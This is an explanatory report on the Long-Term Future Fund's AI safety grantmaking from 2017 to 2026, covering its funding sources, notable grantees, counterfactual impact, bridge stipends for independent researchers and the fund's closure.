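# The Long-Term Future Fund's influence on the growth of AI safety

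## What the fund was and how its influence can be measured

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-supported fund that made small grants between 2017 and 2026 to people and organisations trying to protect humanity's long-run future. In its later years, it mostly funded AI safety, which included research, policy work and training aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking programme that came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. EA Funds is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that launched it.

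The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to the count EA Funds published when the fund closed. The mean grant was about $43,000, enough for about a year of one person's work at the modest rates the fund sometimes paid. For example, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports a grant of $28,320 for eight months of technical safety research. Other funders spent far more over the same years, so it is not obvious how much difference such small grants made, or how anyone could tell.

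### Who gave the money and who decided

Donors to EA Funds picked a broad cause, and a manager who knew the area picked the charities, as the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained in *Introducing the EA Funds*. CEA opened the scheme in February 2017 as a three-month trial, according to Vaughan's *EA Funds beta launch* (2017). *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* reported early totals of $118,342 in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and 403 donors across the whole programme.

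Larger donors came later. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $675,000 in 2021. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who both helped to run the fund.

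In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who became chair in 2021, described how the fund made decisions. The chair assigned each application to a fund manager, who investigated it. By 2023, most applications were reviewed by only one manager, with a second opinion from Bergal. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund alongside their main jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee, Parikh. The part-time model was partly deliberate. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the idea was to rely on people who spent most of their time on safety research, policy or running organisations, rather than on grantmaking.

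CEA could refuse grants that the fund's managers recommended. In April 2019 the managers recommended a $20,000 grant to an individual, and CEA refused it because the request did not meet the legal requirements for such grants, as EA Funds reported in *April 2019* (2019).

### From established organisations to individuals

Nick Beckstead, a CEA trustee who also worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone at first. In March 2017 Beckstead gave the fund's entire balance, $14,838, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new nonprofit offering administrative and technical help to researchers. The nonprofit had asked for $50,000, and the rest came from another donor group and a personal charitable account.

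Grants then became rare. A forum post of July 2018, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), complained about the silence; its author had heard in April that neither of Beckstead's two funds had made a grant since January. Within weeks, Beckstead paid out all the remaining money. The LTFF's share, $917,002, went to four established organisations, more than half of it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety nonprofit. According to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), Beckstead suggested that they spend it on saving staff time, partly because their work was much less short of money than it used to be. The case that these grants changed much is therefore fairly weak. But these two payouts come to less than 3% of the lifetime total, so the fund's record depends almost entirely on later managers' choices.

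A team that included Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, took over in late 2018 and sought smaller and more speculative projects. Its first round gave out only $95,500, although a very short application window drew more than 50 requests. Nearly half went to an AI safety summer school, an online forecasting community and an informal meeting beside a machine learning conference. The rest went to MIRI and Ought, another safety nonprofit. The managers thought Ought was limited more by hiring than by money, and they gave it $10,000 partly to show what kind of organisation they wanted to fund, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018). The April 2019 round was far larger, at $875,150, of which MIRI, Ought and the Center for Applied Rationality together received $250,000.

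In 2021, Bergal replaced three fixed rounds a year with an application form that stayed open all year, and the fund invited requests for between $1,000 and $500,000. It also made public write-ups optional for grantees. Bergal guesses that both changes brought in good applicants whom other funders would have missed. The changes also left outsiders with less information to examine.

Money was plentiful for most of 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November, along with a foundation that had been giving heavily to the same causes. Bergal recalled that applications then increased, decisions became harder, and at least one manager was too busy with the aftermath to do much else. By August 2023 Zhang and Parikh wanted to give away $1 million a month but expected only about $700,000 from individual donors over the next six months. Open Philanthropy had replaced its guaranteed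 fixed amount with an offer of two dollars for each dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million. An appeal raised about $1.1 million within two weeks, or $3.3 million with the match, which eased the shortage for a while.

The fund's own figures clearly show the swing. In the table, the 2020 figures come from Bergal's account. The middle rows come from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (Manifund, 2026), a running digest of who funds the field. The means are simple divisions.

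| Period | Grants | Total paid | Mean grant | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | $37,000 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4 million | $38,000 | 19% |
| 2025 | 20 | $1.2 million | $58,000 | – |

About two fifths of all the grants the LTFF has made fall in the sixteen months covered by the second row. The mean grant barely changed between 2020 and early 2024, so when money ran short the managers funded fewer people rather than making smaller grants. The fall in 2025 is harder to explain. EA Funds' last narrative payout report covers grants made up to March 2024, so the managers never gave the public a grant-by-grant account of the decline.

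### The fund beside larger funders

In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million across 232 grants, by Manifund's estimate, compared with the LTFF's $1.2 million across 20. That was the LTFF's weakest full year in a long time, so a longer period gives a fairer comparison. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that cites an outside analysis of grant databases, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million. The LTFF's lifetime total is roughly a tenth of that, and some of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, gave $35 million in 2025, about the same as the LTFF's lifetime total.

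Manifund also keeps a database of AI safety funding, which by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. The LTFF accounts for about 1% of that money, but its 700 publicly listed grants would make up at most about one in seven of the grants, since some had little to do with AI. The share of grants still gives a better idea of what the fund was for. In Linch's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one fund manager guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many grants as the LTFF, with 10 to 20 times as much money per grant. Another estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

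The share of the $35 million that went to AI varied from year to year. The fund's remit was "longtermist", so it covered anything likely to affect the distant future, including pandemics. In the July 2021 report, a fifth of the money went to a forecasting tournament on existential risks in general. Smaller sums paid for data on how long the effects of referendums last and for a book on the history of longtermist thought. Dividing the fund's successes in AI safety by its whole budget therefore slightly understates its efficiency.

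### The closure

EA Funds announced the closure in August 2026. Parikh, by then the fund's lead, gave the reasons and stressed that the other managers might see them differently. Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several were running large programmes for the same kinds of applicant. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started a platform for pooling funders' decisions.

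The remaining reason was legal. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy created disproportionate work and risk for CEA. Parikh admitted narrowing what the fund would consider as a result, even though these were often the grants Parikh was most excited about. The fund's late grant record therefore probably understates what its managers would have supported with fewer legal constraints.

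EA Funds started a separate fund rather than hire new managers under the LTFF name, because Parikh thought the LTFF's track record was mostly due to "particular people's judgement" and a new team had not earned its reputation. This is sensible, but it is also a reason not to treat the LTFF's own record as a single record. Beckstead, the 2018 team and Bergal's team were largely different people with different tastes, so a success from 2019 is weak evidence of the judgement behind a grant from 2023.

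About $3.7 million remained. The managers planned to give roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the successor fund as a seed grant. Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Habryka's platform, which had not published its first results by 1 November 2026. If the managers grant all of the $2.8 million, the fund's lifetime total will pass $37 million.

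### What would count as influence

The fund's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with its grants and what would have happened without them. Suppose a $40,000 grant starts a project that does $1 million worth of good, and suppose there was an 80% chance that someone else would have paid for it. The grant's expected impact is then the remaining 20%, or $200,000, which is still five times its cost. If the chance was 98%, the figure drops to $20,000 and the grant looks like a poor buy. The project is equally successful in both cases. (The sum leaves out two things that favour the grant: the other funder might have paid months later, and it could spend the money it saved on something else.)

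Nobody can observe the probability that another funder would have paid for a grant, and the fund's managers did not always try to estimate it. In EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), Beckstead wrote that he "did not check much" whether someone else would have funded the first grant. The fund originally planned to pay $572,000 for the forecasting tournament, until another donor covered $372,000 of it. In 2023, Linch and calebp listed some of the LTFF's best-known grants and conceded that, for any one of them, there was a "fairly high probability" that the money would have come from elsewhere in some form.

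In the September 2023 discussion, however, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. The rest might still have applied there, or found a job, if the LTFF had not existed. A former manager also commented under Bergal's post that busy managers relied on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. People with good connections are also more likely to find another funder.

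The same problem applies to donations to the fund. While Open Philanthropy was topping up the fund with fixed grants, an extra dollar from a member of the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Zhang and Parikh presented the 2023 matching scheme partly as a fix for this.

The LTFF practised *hits-based giving*, which means backing many risky projects and expecting a few to succeed on a large scale. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor, it said that most early-stage grants return little or nothing and that the occasional big success makes up for the rest. On this view, a long list of disappointing grants does not show that the fund failed. Judging the fund from a sample of its grants is also unreliable, because the sample may contain none of the big successes. If ten of the 820 grants produced nearly all the value, a reviewer who picked fifty at random would miss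 all ten about half the time.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026, now more than ever* (2026) argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value, because most of the value of giving comes from a few grants. Its leading example is a research group that got its initial $143,000 from four of Manifund's grantmakers in 2023 and later merged into an organisation that received $160 million. This example supports the argument only if the group would have struggled without that first money. The fact that four grantmakers backed it at once suggests that quite a few people already found it promising. Every early funder of a famous organisation can also cite it as proof of their own programme's value.

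Each kind of evidence about the LTFF's influence has limits. Early grantees became prominent after receiving their grants, but talented people might have followed the same path anyway. Grant records show the scale of the fund's grantmaking, and payout reports add what managers expected at the time, without the benefit of hindsight. But by Manifund's count, the public database is about 123 grants and $4.9 million short of the fund's own total, and the missing grants could include a major success or an embarrassing failure. Outside evaluators can check whether projects delivered or whether managers decided sensibly, but another funder might have paid for even a fully successful project.

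None of these shows causation by itself. The most direct test would compare applicants who barely got a grant with those who barely missed one, and follow both groups for several years. The fund had enough applications for this comparison, having turned down 666 of 825 between May 2023 and March 2024.

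## Early grantees who later became prominent

Without such a comparison, the LTFF's supporters usually point to people and organisations it funded before they were well known. The table lists eight of them, roughly in order of how much credit the fund can claim. The totals are minimums because they include only grants in the fund's public reports.

| Recipient | Grants | Total | What they already had | The fund's role |
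|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | 2019–2024 | $276,000 | A YouTube channel and small donations | First large funder |
| MATS | 2022 | $347,000 | Mentors and a parent group at Stanford | Very early funder |
| Alex Turner | 2019–2023 | $457,000 | A PhD place and a promising method | One of several |
| John Wentworth | 2021–2022 | $215,000 | Influential posts | One of several |
| David Krueger | 2021 | $200,000 | A Cambridge faculty job | One of several |
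| Noemi Dreksler | 2021 | $100,000 or $232,000 | Surveys under way | One of several |
| Ought | 2018–2019 | $60,000 | A team and two main funders | Late addition |
| Gabriel Mukobi | 2023 | $41,000 | A Stanford degree and research experience | Late addition |

### Robert Miles and the cost of a view

Robert Miles makes videos that explain AI safety to technical viewers. When the fund gave him $39,000 in April 2019, videos on his own YouTube channel averaged about 20,000 views. He also presented on Computerphile, a bigger channel about computer science, where his videos often passed 100,000 views. According to EA Funds, Habryka, who recommended the grant, didn't know of anyone else in the field who had worked seriously at making good videos.

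Zhang, Parikh and colleagues call the LTFF Miles's "first significant funder". This is the fund's own description, but it seems right, since Miles's other income from the channel was about $12,000 a year in regular donations through Patreon and probably some advertising revenue.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, counted nine videos in the two years after the grant, with an average of 107,000 views each, or 963,000 in total. Assuming one grant a year, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) put the cost at about 7 cents a view. This is slightly too low. The fund gave Miles another $60,000 in 2020, according to its *September 2020* (2020) report. If both grants went entirely to those nine videos, the fund paid $99,000, or about 10 cents a view.

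The fund also has to share the credit with the people who donated through Patreon. Sempere framed this in terms of the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors according to how much each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Sempere didn't calculate it, but suggested that even something like 30 cents a view would be cheap. The fund's cost per view would rise from 7 cents to 30 only if it deserved about a quarter of the credit. By money alone, it deserves about four fifths ($99,000 of $123,000), which gives about 9 cents. So 30 cents is a cautious figure, unless most of the credit should go to Miles for working at well below market pay.

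The bigger problem is that the view count doesn't show how many viewers became researchers. At 10 cents a view, the fund would pay $1,000 per new researcher if one viewer in 10,000 joined the field, and $100,000 if one in a million did. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but admitted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is hard to measure.

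The closest thing to evidence on this is Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety video channels. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they work in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch and Chen also found about $300,000 of LTFF grants to Miles. If his videos recruited only those three people, and the fund deserved all the credit, each recruit cost $100,000, about what the fund often paid for a year of one researcher's work. The real cost is probably lower, since an informal survey would miss most recruits. But some of the three may have found Miles through the early Computerphile videos, which the fund didn't pay for.

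Other video makers disputed the study's method. One commented that people think of Miles first mainly because he started first. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argued that the study's basic unit, minutes watched, is the wrong measure if the goal is for viewers to act.

The fund's later grants to Miles probably achieved less than its earlier grants. In March 2023 it paid $54,962 for more people to write for AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that Miles runs. A further $121,575 covered a year's stipend, contractors and other costs. Zhang thought the work outside YouTube was less valuable than the videos, and Miles had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one. But a typical Miles video was by then getting 100,000 to 200,000 views, and in 2025 Abramovitch and Chen still used Miles as the standard for measuring everyone else.

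### MATS and other new projects

The LTFF's claim on MATS, the mentoring programme for new researchers, is nearly as good. In February 2022 the fund gave Oliver Zhang $3,600 to run a mentorship programme in alignment theory with the researcher Evan Hubinger. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) Four months later it gave $316,000 to the programme, which was then called SERI MATS, and a further $27,000 to a manager for work already done on the first two rounds. The ARM Fund's *Grants* page names Oliver Zhang as one of two recipients of the large grant, so the $3,600 almost certainly went to the programme's first round. (LTFF managers launched the ARM Fund in December 2023 to make grants only for AI risks.)

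In the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Parikh recalled that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research at the time. MATS had seven mentors when the fund made the large grant and fifteen by the time of the report. By late 2024, Linchuan Zhang was listing MATS among the organisations that had taken over some of the LTFF's work with newcomers.

Hubinger had been an LTFF fund manager the year before, and in 2021 the fund had also given $60,000 to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the "SERI" in the programme's original name. People with these connections could probably have found $3,600 elsewhere. The $316,000 would have been harder to replace quickly, and Parikh believed the programme had substantially increased the number of mentored places in the field. The case for the fund's influence therefore rests mostly on the larger grant.

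AI Safety Camp has similar aims and received at least $223,500 over four grants from 2019 to 2022, but the case for it is weaker. It had run two camps before its $25,000 grant in April 2019, and another CEA grant programme had considered paying for the next one. Habryka was unsure whether past camps had done much good. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, the organisers credited the camps with two conference papers, about ten blog posts and several people entering the field sooner, but added that it was hard to know what would have happened otherwise.

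The fund also helped to create another funder, Manifund. In February 2022 it paid $200,000 for three people to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a website where users bet play money on future events. The team, which included Austin Chen, later started Manifund. Zhang originally recommended the grant as a bet on three strong software engineers. By June 2023 Zhang was less sure of the grant's value, partly because money had become much scarcer, but was excited that the team was experimenting with new ways of giving grants.

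### Researchers with a track record

In the next four cases, the fund mostly gave time, students or equipment to people who were already doing well.

In April 2019 the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student who was teaching to pay the bills, so that Turner could spend more time on research. Turner had already designed a way to discourage AI systems from causing large side effects, and had worked with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka doubted that this line of work would solve the most important problems, and would not have recommended the grant without praise from researchers Habryka trusted. But Habryka liked how Turner worked, which included reading mathematics textbooks, publishing ideas early and asking for criticism.

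The fund made five more grants by April 2023, including $115,411 for a team of five and $220,000 for a year of Turner's own work. Habryka still disagreed with much of the research but called the grants "probably among the best" the fund had made in recent years. One reason was the team's work on steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it runs. Habryka was less happy with Turner's proofs about when AI systems seek power, because their formal style led readers to overestimate what Turner had shown.

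Turner later joined Google DeepMind. As a PhD student with a promising method and good collaborators, Turner would probably have stayed in the field without the first $30,000. The fund has a better claim to credit for the later work, which it kept funding for four years while one of its managers doubted the research direction.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had also published a lot of well-regarded work by 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report describes a $35,000 grant for him to test the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that very different minds tend to learn the same basic concepts because of how the world is structured. If this is true, AI systems may already represent many of the things humans care about. Four of the six managers gave the grant the highest possible score. Hubinger argued that researchers who have done good work should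 get "a sort of tenure", so that they can follow ideas other people don't find exciting.

Later that year the managers recommended another $50,000 for Wentworth, but a private funder paid it. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) explains that the managers worried an open-ended grant might cover work that a charity couldn't legally support. The fund deserves some credit for finding and checking the opportunity. But the LTFF's total spending doesn't include the $50,000, so anyone who counts the grant's results as a success for the fund should also count the money as a cost. In 2022 the LTFF paid $180,000 for another year. By then Wentworth was a MATS mentor and had an apprentice, whose nine-month salary of $45,000 the fund also paid.

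The fund gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for students and computing just after Cambridge hired him. Krueger had already co-written several research agendas in AI safety, and would have had a research group without the grant, but a smaller one. His job offer had come after many scholarship deadlines, so that year's applicants were ineligible for most other funding. The wider lab also had only about two graphics processors per student for running experiments. The fund arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any grant the Survival and Flourishing Fund made to Krueger, which could have cut its net cost to $80,000.

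Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed the grant, thought it "barely" worth making on its short-term benefits alone. The larger hope was that a safety group at a top university would attract students from outside effective altruism. Mukobi, a later grantee, interned at the lab, and in 2022 the fund paid $12,321 for the researcher Alan Chan to visit for four months. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal.

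Noemi Dreksler runs surveys of what experts and the public think about AI. The December 2021 report lists $99,551 for two years of this work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that was not yet a separate organisation when Dreksler applied. The ARM Fund lists $231,608 for what looks like the same grant, and neither page explains the difference. Bergal hoped that a specialist would become unusually quick at running surveys and make them cheap for others to commission. Several surveys, including one of economists, were already under way, so the fund helped to continue an existing research programme. It gave the centre itself another $401,537 in April 2022.

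### Late additions

Ought is probably the best-known organisation in the table, because it later built Elicit, an AI tool for searching and summarising research papers. The fund had very little to do with this. In April 2019 it gave Ought $50,000 on top of the earlier $10,000, partly to make Ought less dependent on the two other sources that provided nearly all of its money. This was a reasonable goal, but Ought would almost certainly have carried on without the grant.

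Metaculus, a forecasting website, had about 10,000 registered users when it asked for $150,000 in 2019. The fund gave it $70,000. Habryka was worried that nobody worked on the site full time, and hoped the money would help it hire someone who would.

Gabriel Mukobi had founded and led Stanford's AI alignment group before the fund offered $40,680 towards a master's degree there in September 2023. Mukobi reported that the grant replaced part-time jobs and left more time for research. Mukobi went on to publish several papers and receive offers from four of six PhD programmes, and finished the master's three months early without needing all of the money. But Mukobi already had perfect grades and several research internships, and was likely to get into a PhD programme anyway. Gleave wrote in 2021 that the fund's PhD grants had mostly helped people start sooner, and had rarely changed where they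 ended up. Mukobi's grant seems to fit this pattern.

### From grants to papers

The paper easiest to trace to the fund came from a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer, who had never done a technical AI safety project before. Clymer used the money to rent processors and test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They often didn't, even when they seemed to know the right answers. Clymer and co-authors published the paper and the test. Few large funders would have bothered to process an application for such a small grant.

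Zhang made a much bigger claim about sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a neural network's internal activity into separate, interpretable features. The LTFF supported several independent researchers working on them, including Logan Smith, who received $40,000 for six months. Zhang described the work as similar to research that Anthropic published later, and believed that Anthropic had hired some of the grantees. A senior researcher who read a draft of the report strongly disagreed, saying that the two sets of results came out at around the same time and that only Anthropic's were convincing enough for others to build on. Zhang and colleagues included the objection in the report, and Zhang admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it.

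The managers rarely wrote down what they thought would happen without a grant, but they did for Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 in 2023 to study how a type of neural network makes decisions. Thomas Larsen expected that without the grant, Bloom would look for money elsewhere and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation, and he thought the job applications would probably fail. Bloom got more funding from another source soon afterwards. That source might have funded Bloom from the start, or might have done so only because of what Bloom did with the first grant.

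### Searching for names

Zhang's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) suggests that readers can quickly see the fund's influence by thinking of people they respect in AI safety, especially junior ones, and searching online for each name together with "LTFF". Zhang believes that many people now doing useful work owe a good part of their start to the fund.

A list compiled without the fund in mind provides a fairer test. Of the seven mentors MATS had in mid-2022, at least two received LTFF grants that year: Wentworth, and Stuart Armstrong, who got $33,762 to set up a research company. Hubinger is also linked to the fund, but as a former manager. Two out of seven is a large share for such a small fund, and the mentors were senior, so the share among junior researchers may well be higher.

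Some search results would be misleading, however. Marius Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The fund gave Hobbhahn $80,103 in 2022, but this was for research during a PhD and for a pilot project to help people enter the field faster. FAR AI, another research organisation, would appear because it handled a $40,000 grant for two other people. The search would also miss some grantees, since 52 of the 327 in the April 2023 report asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants.

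Even a perfect search couldn't show that the grants made a difference. If the LTFF had funded 30% of everyone who tried to enter the field and had no effect on any of them, about 30% of those who succeeded would still be grantees. To find an effect, Zhang would need to show that grantees are more common among people who succeeded than among similar people who tried and gave up, but hardly anyone remembers the names of those who gave up.

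Looking only at successful grantees also leaves out most of what the fund paid for. The eight recipients in the table account for about $1.8 million, or 5% of the fund's lifetime spending. In April 2019, Turner was one of six people who received $30,000 each. Habryka had serious doubts about Turner's research direction, while another manager called the direction of one of the other five "very promising". A donor reading those write-ups at the time would have struggled to guess which of the six would become best known.

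## Support for independent researchers between larger grants

Most LTFF grantees never became well known. Many of them wanted only enough money to keep doing research for a few more months. *Bridge funding* is a short stipend that supports a researcher until a job, a training programme or a larger grant begins. Independent researchers have no salary from a laboratory, university or nonprofit, so without bridge funding they may have to take unrelated work.

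The best record of these stipends is the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) on the 327 grants made between January 2022 and April 2023. Managers accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening, and the median response time was 29 days.

### What a stipend covered

By a rough count of the 261 grants in the report's main table, 52% supported research by individuals and another 21% paid for study or a career change. The research grants accounted for about half of the money and the study and career grants for about a tenth, so the average study or career grant was about half the size of the average research grant.

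Most applicants were early in their careers, but their backgrounds varied. Brian Porter received $60,000 for a year to move from academic philosophy into alignment research. Jacques Thibodeau received $22,000 to spend three more months on a project that began at AI Safety Camp. One anonymous grantee received $12,000 to cover two months of living costs while waiting to join an American think tank.

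The think tank grant is bridge funding in the strict sense. Only about six grant descriptions mention bridge funding or name the job, degree or programme that the money led up to. These grants total about $71,000, less than 1% of what the fund paid out. Most stipends were bridge funding in a looser sense, because the researcher had a project but no set job, degree or programme to follow.

Six months was the most common grant length. The table lists 26 grants for six months of one person's time, averaging about $35,000. They ranged from $4,524 for self-study to $70,000 for an overview of alignment research.

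To set a stipend, a manager often estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, took 70% of that, and adjusted the request if it was far from the result. The fund didn't provide health insurance, an office or administrative help, and Habryka thought that self-employed people need 20 to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. Under the 70% rule, an engineer who could earn $150,000 in industry would get $105,000. If Habryka's estimate is right, that is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500.

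### What came next

The next step was often another LTFF grant. Max Kaufmann received $7,000 in April 2022, $20,000 in November 2022 for four months, and $45,000 in March 2023 for nine months of work with the researcher Owain Evans and others.

The fund also made at least seven grants, worth about $461,000 in total, to help ten people who had just been through MATS continue their work. This is more than the roughly $347,000 it gave to MATS itself, so its support for scholars after the programme may have mattered at least as much as its better-known grants to the programme.

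Joseph Bloom's case shows bridge funding working as intended. The LTFF paid for six months of Bloom's research from early 2023. In July, two Manifund grantmakers gave Bloom $25,000, which paid for another six months. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Manifund also paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. He would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" and founded a research organisation a year later. But Manifund chose both cases as examples of success, so we can't infer much from them about the typical stipend.

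In 2023, donors asked the LTFF how many people with study grants were doing useful work several years later. The fund had no public answer. A manager replied that informal checks looked encouraging and that the fund was trying to get outside groups to do a proper evaluation.

### Zhang's case for small grants

In December 2024, Linchuan Zhang argued in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that the field needed something like the LTFF and that no other funder fully filled that role. Part of the argument was that most large funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

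This is roughly right about typical grants, but "minimum" is too strong. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's about $390,000. But Coefficient has made grants as small as $12,000, and until September 2026 it ran its own programme for people changing careers, according to Manifund. Some of its money also reached individuals through other groups. FAR AI's *Grantmaking* page describes grants to academics and independent researchers from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, but FAR AI only considered people nominated by established experts, because it had little capacity to assess applications.

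Large funders probably avoid small grants mainly because of staff time. If checking a $40,000 application takes even a tenth as long as checking a $2 million one, the small grant uses five times as much staff time per dollar. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, explains that they closed an open call for proposals because they had too few people to run it alongside their other work. They expected to direct about $1 billion that year.

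The nearest substitute was Manifund, which funded 144 projects in 2025, seven times as many as the LTFF, at an average of about $41,000. Zhang objected that nobody at Manifund is obliged to look at any given proposal, and that proposals are always public, which doesn't suit people who have private circumstances to explain.

Zhang also wrote that more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort applied to the LTFF, many or most of them with competitive applications. The fund could count its own applications, so the figure is probably accurate. It suggests that many scholars finished the programme with nothing certain lined up. If the LTFF had accepted them at its overall 2023–2024 rate of 19%, it would have funded about one in eight scholars in a cohort. The real share was probably higher, since MATS scholars were stronger than the average applicant.

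Zhang estimated that $1 million funded about ten person-years of work, at $100,000 each. The six-month stipends in the 2022–2023 table work out to about $70,000 a year, so the same amount would fund about fourteen person-years. Zhang's estimate therefore looks slightly low for that period, though stipends may have risen since. Zhang also estimated that many grantees could have earned $200,000 to $500,000 as software engineers, which would mean they gave up much of their potential income to do this work.

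### Independence from AI companies

Zhang also argued that researchers on LTFF stipends could speak more freely, though this is harder to test. AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and Zhang worried that people who want a job at one of these companies will be slower to criticise it.

The fund did support some work that an AI company would be unlikely to pay for. In 2023 it approved $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic and elsewhere, to start Palisade Research. Ladish planned to show the public and governments how AI systems could be used for hacking. Parikh noted that this kind of work could increase political support for slowing AI down.

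But many people on stipends were looking for jobs too. Zhang expected MATS scholars to use their grants to build a track record for job applications. Some of those jobs were at AI companies, so these scholars had the same reason to be careful about what they said.

Depending on grants also puts pressure on independent researchers, who can lose funding over something they say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, an earlier LTFF grantee, because of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This is not evidence that funders punish criticism of AI companies.

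The donors aren't entirely separate from the industry either. Two important sources of the LTFF's money were Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of their wealth depends on AI. An LTFF stipend was still more independent than a company salary, because no AI company decided whether to renew it.

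Zhang hoped that governments would take over some of this role within three to five years, and that has partly happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a £27 million pool led by the institute, although Anthropic and OpenAI also back the pool. Companies also support outside researchers directly. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service, which can help with experiments but don't cover living costs.

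### Delays, held grants and working alone

The median reply took 29 days, so half of applicants waited longer, some of them much longer. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 emailed the fund twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund replied only after the applicant complained in a comment under the payout report, and a manager apologised for missing the emails. Someone who needs funding for a two-month gap between grants can easily get an answer after the gap is over.

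The managers were also receiving more applications. Bergal and colleagues reported that the average rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund was short of money as well, and it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar. After a commenter said they had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold, a manager replied that the fund planned to notify the people affected that week.

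These delays matter most for people without savings. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor, it noted that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Short stipends make the problem worse. A researcher with six months of funding who expects to wait a month for a reply has to apply again by the fifth month, usually with only unfinished work to show.

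Most grantees also had no manager. Zhang admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience, and thought that having a mentor and an organisation probably helped trainees a lot. Thomas Larsen, who assessed Bloom's application, thought people usually get more done inside an organisation, so he encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs as well. Some grants, such as Kaufmann's third, avoided this problem by paying for work with a named senior researcher. By late 2024 the fund was making fewer grants to complete beginners and more to people with some training.

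### What an extra dollar bought

Managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. To show donors what these thresholds meant, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* ranked six months of real applications and blended some into fictional examples. The table shows one grant to an individual for each level of funding.

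| Raised over six months | A grant the fund could then add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year of research by a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate | $55,000 |
| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $5 million | Nine months for a machine learning graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations | $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | A year for a PhD graduate whose earlier study grant had produced little | $85,000 |
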